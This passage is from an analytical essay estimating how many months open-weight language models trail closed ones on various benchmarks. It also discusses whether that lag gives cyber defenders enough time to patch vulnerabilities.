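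Mozilla also estimates that open models are doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. This projection is hard to reconcile with Epoch's finding that the lag has grown slightly, and Mozilla calls its calculation simplified.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue against fitting one trend at all. People design a benchmark to separate the models of their day. Developers then improve until nearly every model scores well, at which point the benchmark shows almost no gap. Using a new benchmark for old models has the opposite problem, because they all score near the bottom and their order is mostly noise, as yaroslavvb (2026) notes in *How far behind is open-source AI?*

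Cloutier and colleagues therefore divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and use different benchmarks for each. They find that in each new era, open models took half as long as in the previous one to match the era's first closed model. Three eras give only two halvings, which is weak evidence of a trend.

*How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, seems to contradict this. It finds that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Both findings could be right if open developers are copying each breakthrough sooner while closed labs are improving on their breakthroughs faster than before. An open model that matches the first closed reasoning model can still be far behind the latest one.

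The lag also depends on the task. yaroslavvb estimated that the open model GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on a general index. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the same model four months behind on short hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on long simulated attacks. AISI gives the second result less weight because it is based on fewer simulations.

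| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Five major releases, on the day the weights came out | 64 to 175 days |
| Epoch AI | Daily average, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| Mozilla | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
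| AISI | Hacking tests of two open models | 4 to 7 months |

### Familiar tests and unreleased models

The lag is about twice as long on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see. This is probably because open-model developers train more heavily on material resembling the public tests, or don't fully remove the test questions from their training data. If so, a short lag on a public benchmark is partly a result of training for that benchmark.

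The figure from private benchmarks may be too high, though. Testers often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a host that runs the model badly lowers its score. OpenAI also had some access to FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and this may have raised the closed models' results. Even a lag of ten months would be consistent with the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which puts it at less than a year.

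A test's scoring rules can affect the gap between open and closed models as much as its questions do. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) rescored a test of cyber-defence work. On one part of the test, the new rules raised the typical closed model's score from 0.43 to 0.70, while the typical open model's score stayed at 0.63. The best open and closed models remained almost level.

Tests based on people's actual work are rarer. *Archi* (2026) describes an AI assistant for staff at CMS, a particle physics experiment at CERN. The best version built on Alibaba's open Qwen models matched one built on GPT-5.3, then about four months old. That gap is close to Epoch's average, but the result comes from only one workplace.

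The true lag is longer than any of these figures because labs have models before they release them. Anthropic gave selected partners Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, nine weeks before it released Fable 5 to the public. Ergo matched Fable 5 after 175 days. If Mythos Preview would also have matched Ergo's score, Ergo was at least 238 days behind Anthropic.

### Using, running and building

A capability can spread in three ways. People may be able to use it, run it without the lab's permission, or build the next model themselves. The lag in benchmark scores between closed and open models mostly measures how long the second takes.

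People with access to a closed lab's tools can use new capabilities first. Glasswing's partners were searching their code with Mythos Preview in April, when nobody could download a similar model. Open weights take longer to arrive, but then many companies can sell access to the same model, as seven did with K3 on its first day. Open-weight models can also be far cheaper to use. At list prices, AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 a run with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far.

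Protocols also help, because a service with an MCP server can work with a new model as soon as the user's application supports that model. Research findings, such as the Unique Games theorem, can spread without any model.

People can run a model independently only if they have its weights. Hugging Face could investigate its breach with GLM-5.2 because no provider could refuse the request. But most people can't run the open models used to measure the lag behind closed labs. According to Mozilla, the best model that fits on one server scores ten points below the overall leader on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scores 23 points below.

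*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) finds that about three-quarters of open-model downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion weights. K3, by comparison, has 2.8 trillion. As of August 2025, closed labs' capabilities took up to a year to reach someone with one consumer graphics chip, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

Having the weights doesn't guarantee that a company will use them, either. In Mozilla's survey of developers, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Developers named the cost of computing as an obstacle more often than the quality of the models (27% against 17%). Published methods for shrinking a model can help lower that cost, as can releasing the model already compressed. The larger gpt-oss model fits on one chip because it was released that way.

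Methods matter most to people who want to build the next model, and Google's transformer paper is still the best example. Even a partial account of a method can be enough to work from. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that a small academic team with limited public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, within seven months of its release. Several companies also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, partly because they knew from o1 that it was possible.

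Weights help builders less, though builders can fine-tune a released model, distil it or study its internal workings. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that some research also needs the training data or checkpoints. Access to a closed model is a weak substitute for either, as Epoch's rediscovery test showed, and the labs' contracts restrict its use for building competitors.

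None of these contributions supplies computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch expects labs with less computing power to struggle to make up a tenfold difference, whatever they learn from richer competitors.

### Why the lag doesn't measure the contributions

A closed lab can release a useful model without changing the lag, because the lag depends only on the best open model. The larger gpt-oss model scored 140.8 on Epoch's index, but eleven days earlier Alibaba had released a Qwen model that scored 145.8, so gpt-oss didn't shorten the lag. The same is probably true of Muse Spark Open, which ranked behind two Chinese models when it came out.

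The lag may also not reflect the effect of a published method. If a paper improves open and closed models equally, the lag stays the same even though everybody has better models. It shrinks only when a contribution helps open developers more than it helps closed labs.

When the gap between open and closed models shrinks, the reason may be open developers' own research, their reading of academic papers, or distillation (training on a closed model's outputs), rather than closed labs' contributions. Epoch's rough guess is that distillation lets a developer match a closed model's general abilities with several times less computing, but not ten times less.

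In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important. It is most useful when a model enters a new field where American labs are far ahead, such as research-level physics. Developers then have a lot of reinforcement learning to do, which accounts for a growing share of the final performance. The strongest closed model also often isn't the best teacher.

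Training the same model with and without a contribution is the cleanest way to isolate its effect. *The Distillation Game* (2026) did this for distillation, using a small Llama model and two sets of mathematics problems. One version learned from questions and answers alone, while others also learned from the written reasoning of closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

| Training | GSM8K, school maths problems | MATH, harder problems |
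|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Closed models' reasoning | 51.8–54.8% | 12.1–16.3% |

The reasoning helped greatly on the easier problems but added only 1 to 5 percentage points on the harder ones. A model with 3 billion weights may be too small to learn more. Either way, nobody can convert these results into a number of days for K3.

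Researchers can instead look for events that affected one group of people and not another, as Habibi did with the release of the first Llama. Habibi knew of no earlier evidence of this kind on whether open-source software stimulates research. But the study measured activity on GitHub, which can rise sharply without open models catching up any sooner. No published study seems to have isolated the effect of closed labs' contributions on how long open models take to catch up.

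The free subscriptions would be easier to study. Anthropic originally required 5,000 GitHub stars, and a project with 4,900 is probably much like one with 5,100. Researchers could learn a good deal about the subscriptions' effect by comparing how quickly projects just above and just below 5,000 stars fixed bugs afterwards. Some projects with fewer stars qualified through their downloads, so Anthropic would need to disclose who received a subscription.

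### Is a few months enough for defenders?

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. According to Axios, Z.ai said on 14 August that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, which puts their release at around 28 August. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building attacks in Anthropic's own tests, so the head start in that skill lasted only about 143 days.

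In June, Anthropic expected rivals to need another 6 to 12 months, but a model anyone could download came close in under three. The head start may have been longer in other kinds of hacking. In October, Epoch placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on an index of several cyber tests.

Developers usually get 90 days to patch a flaw, and users get another 45 to install the patch. Only flaws reported in the first eight days of Project Glasswing could have had the full 135 days before GLM-5.3 was due. For a flaw reported on 22 May, that period would have ended on 4 October.

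Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, well within the 143-day head start. But at most 39% of the reports Anthropic had sent by 22 May had a known patch by 2 November, about two months after GLM-5.3's release. The head start was too short for the same few volunteers to fix thousands of flaws.

Organisations with paid staff used the time better. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, about as many as it had fixed in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

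Even a prompt bug fix can help attackers if it reaches users late. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla says it ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. But Firefox is open source, so anyone can see the corrected code. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases before users could get the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

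Some defenders can't move that fast. Papadatos of SaferAI told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't.

A lab that lends a model to defenders can't choose how long their head start lasts, because another developer's release can end it. But the lab can report flaws sooner and pay for more of the patching. If maintainers met Anthropic's new 30-day target for serious flaws and users again took 45 days to install each patch, a flaw would take 75 days from report to installation. In a head start as long as the last one, Anthropic could then send reports for the first 68 days and users would still have time to install the patches before it ended, if maintainers could keep up.
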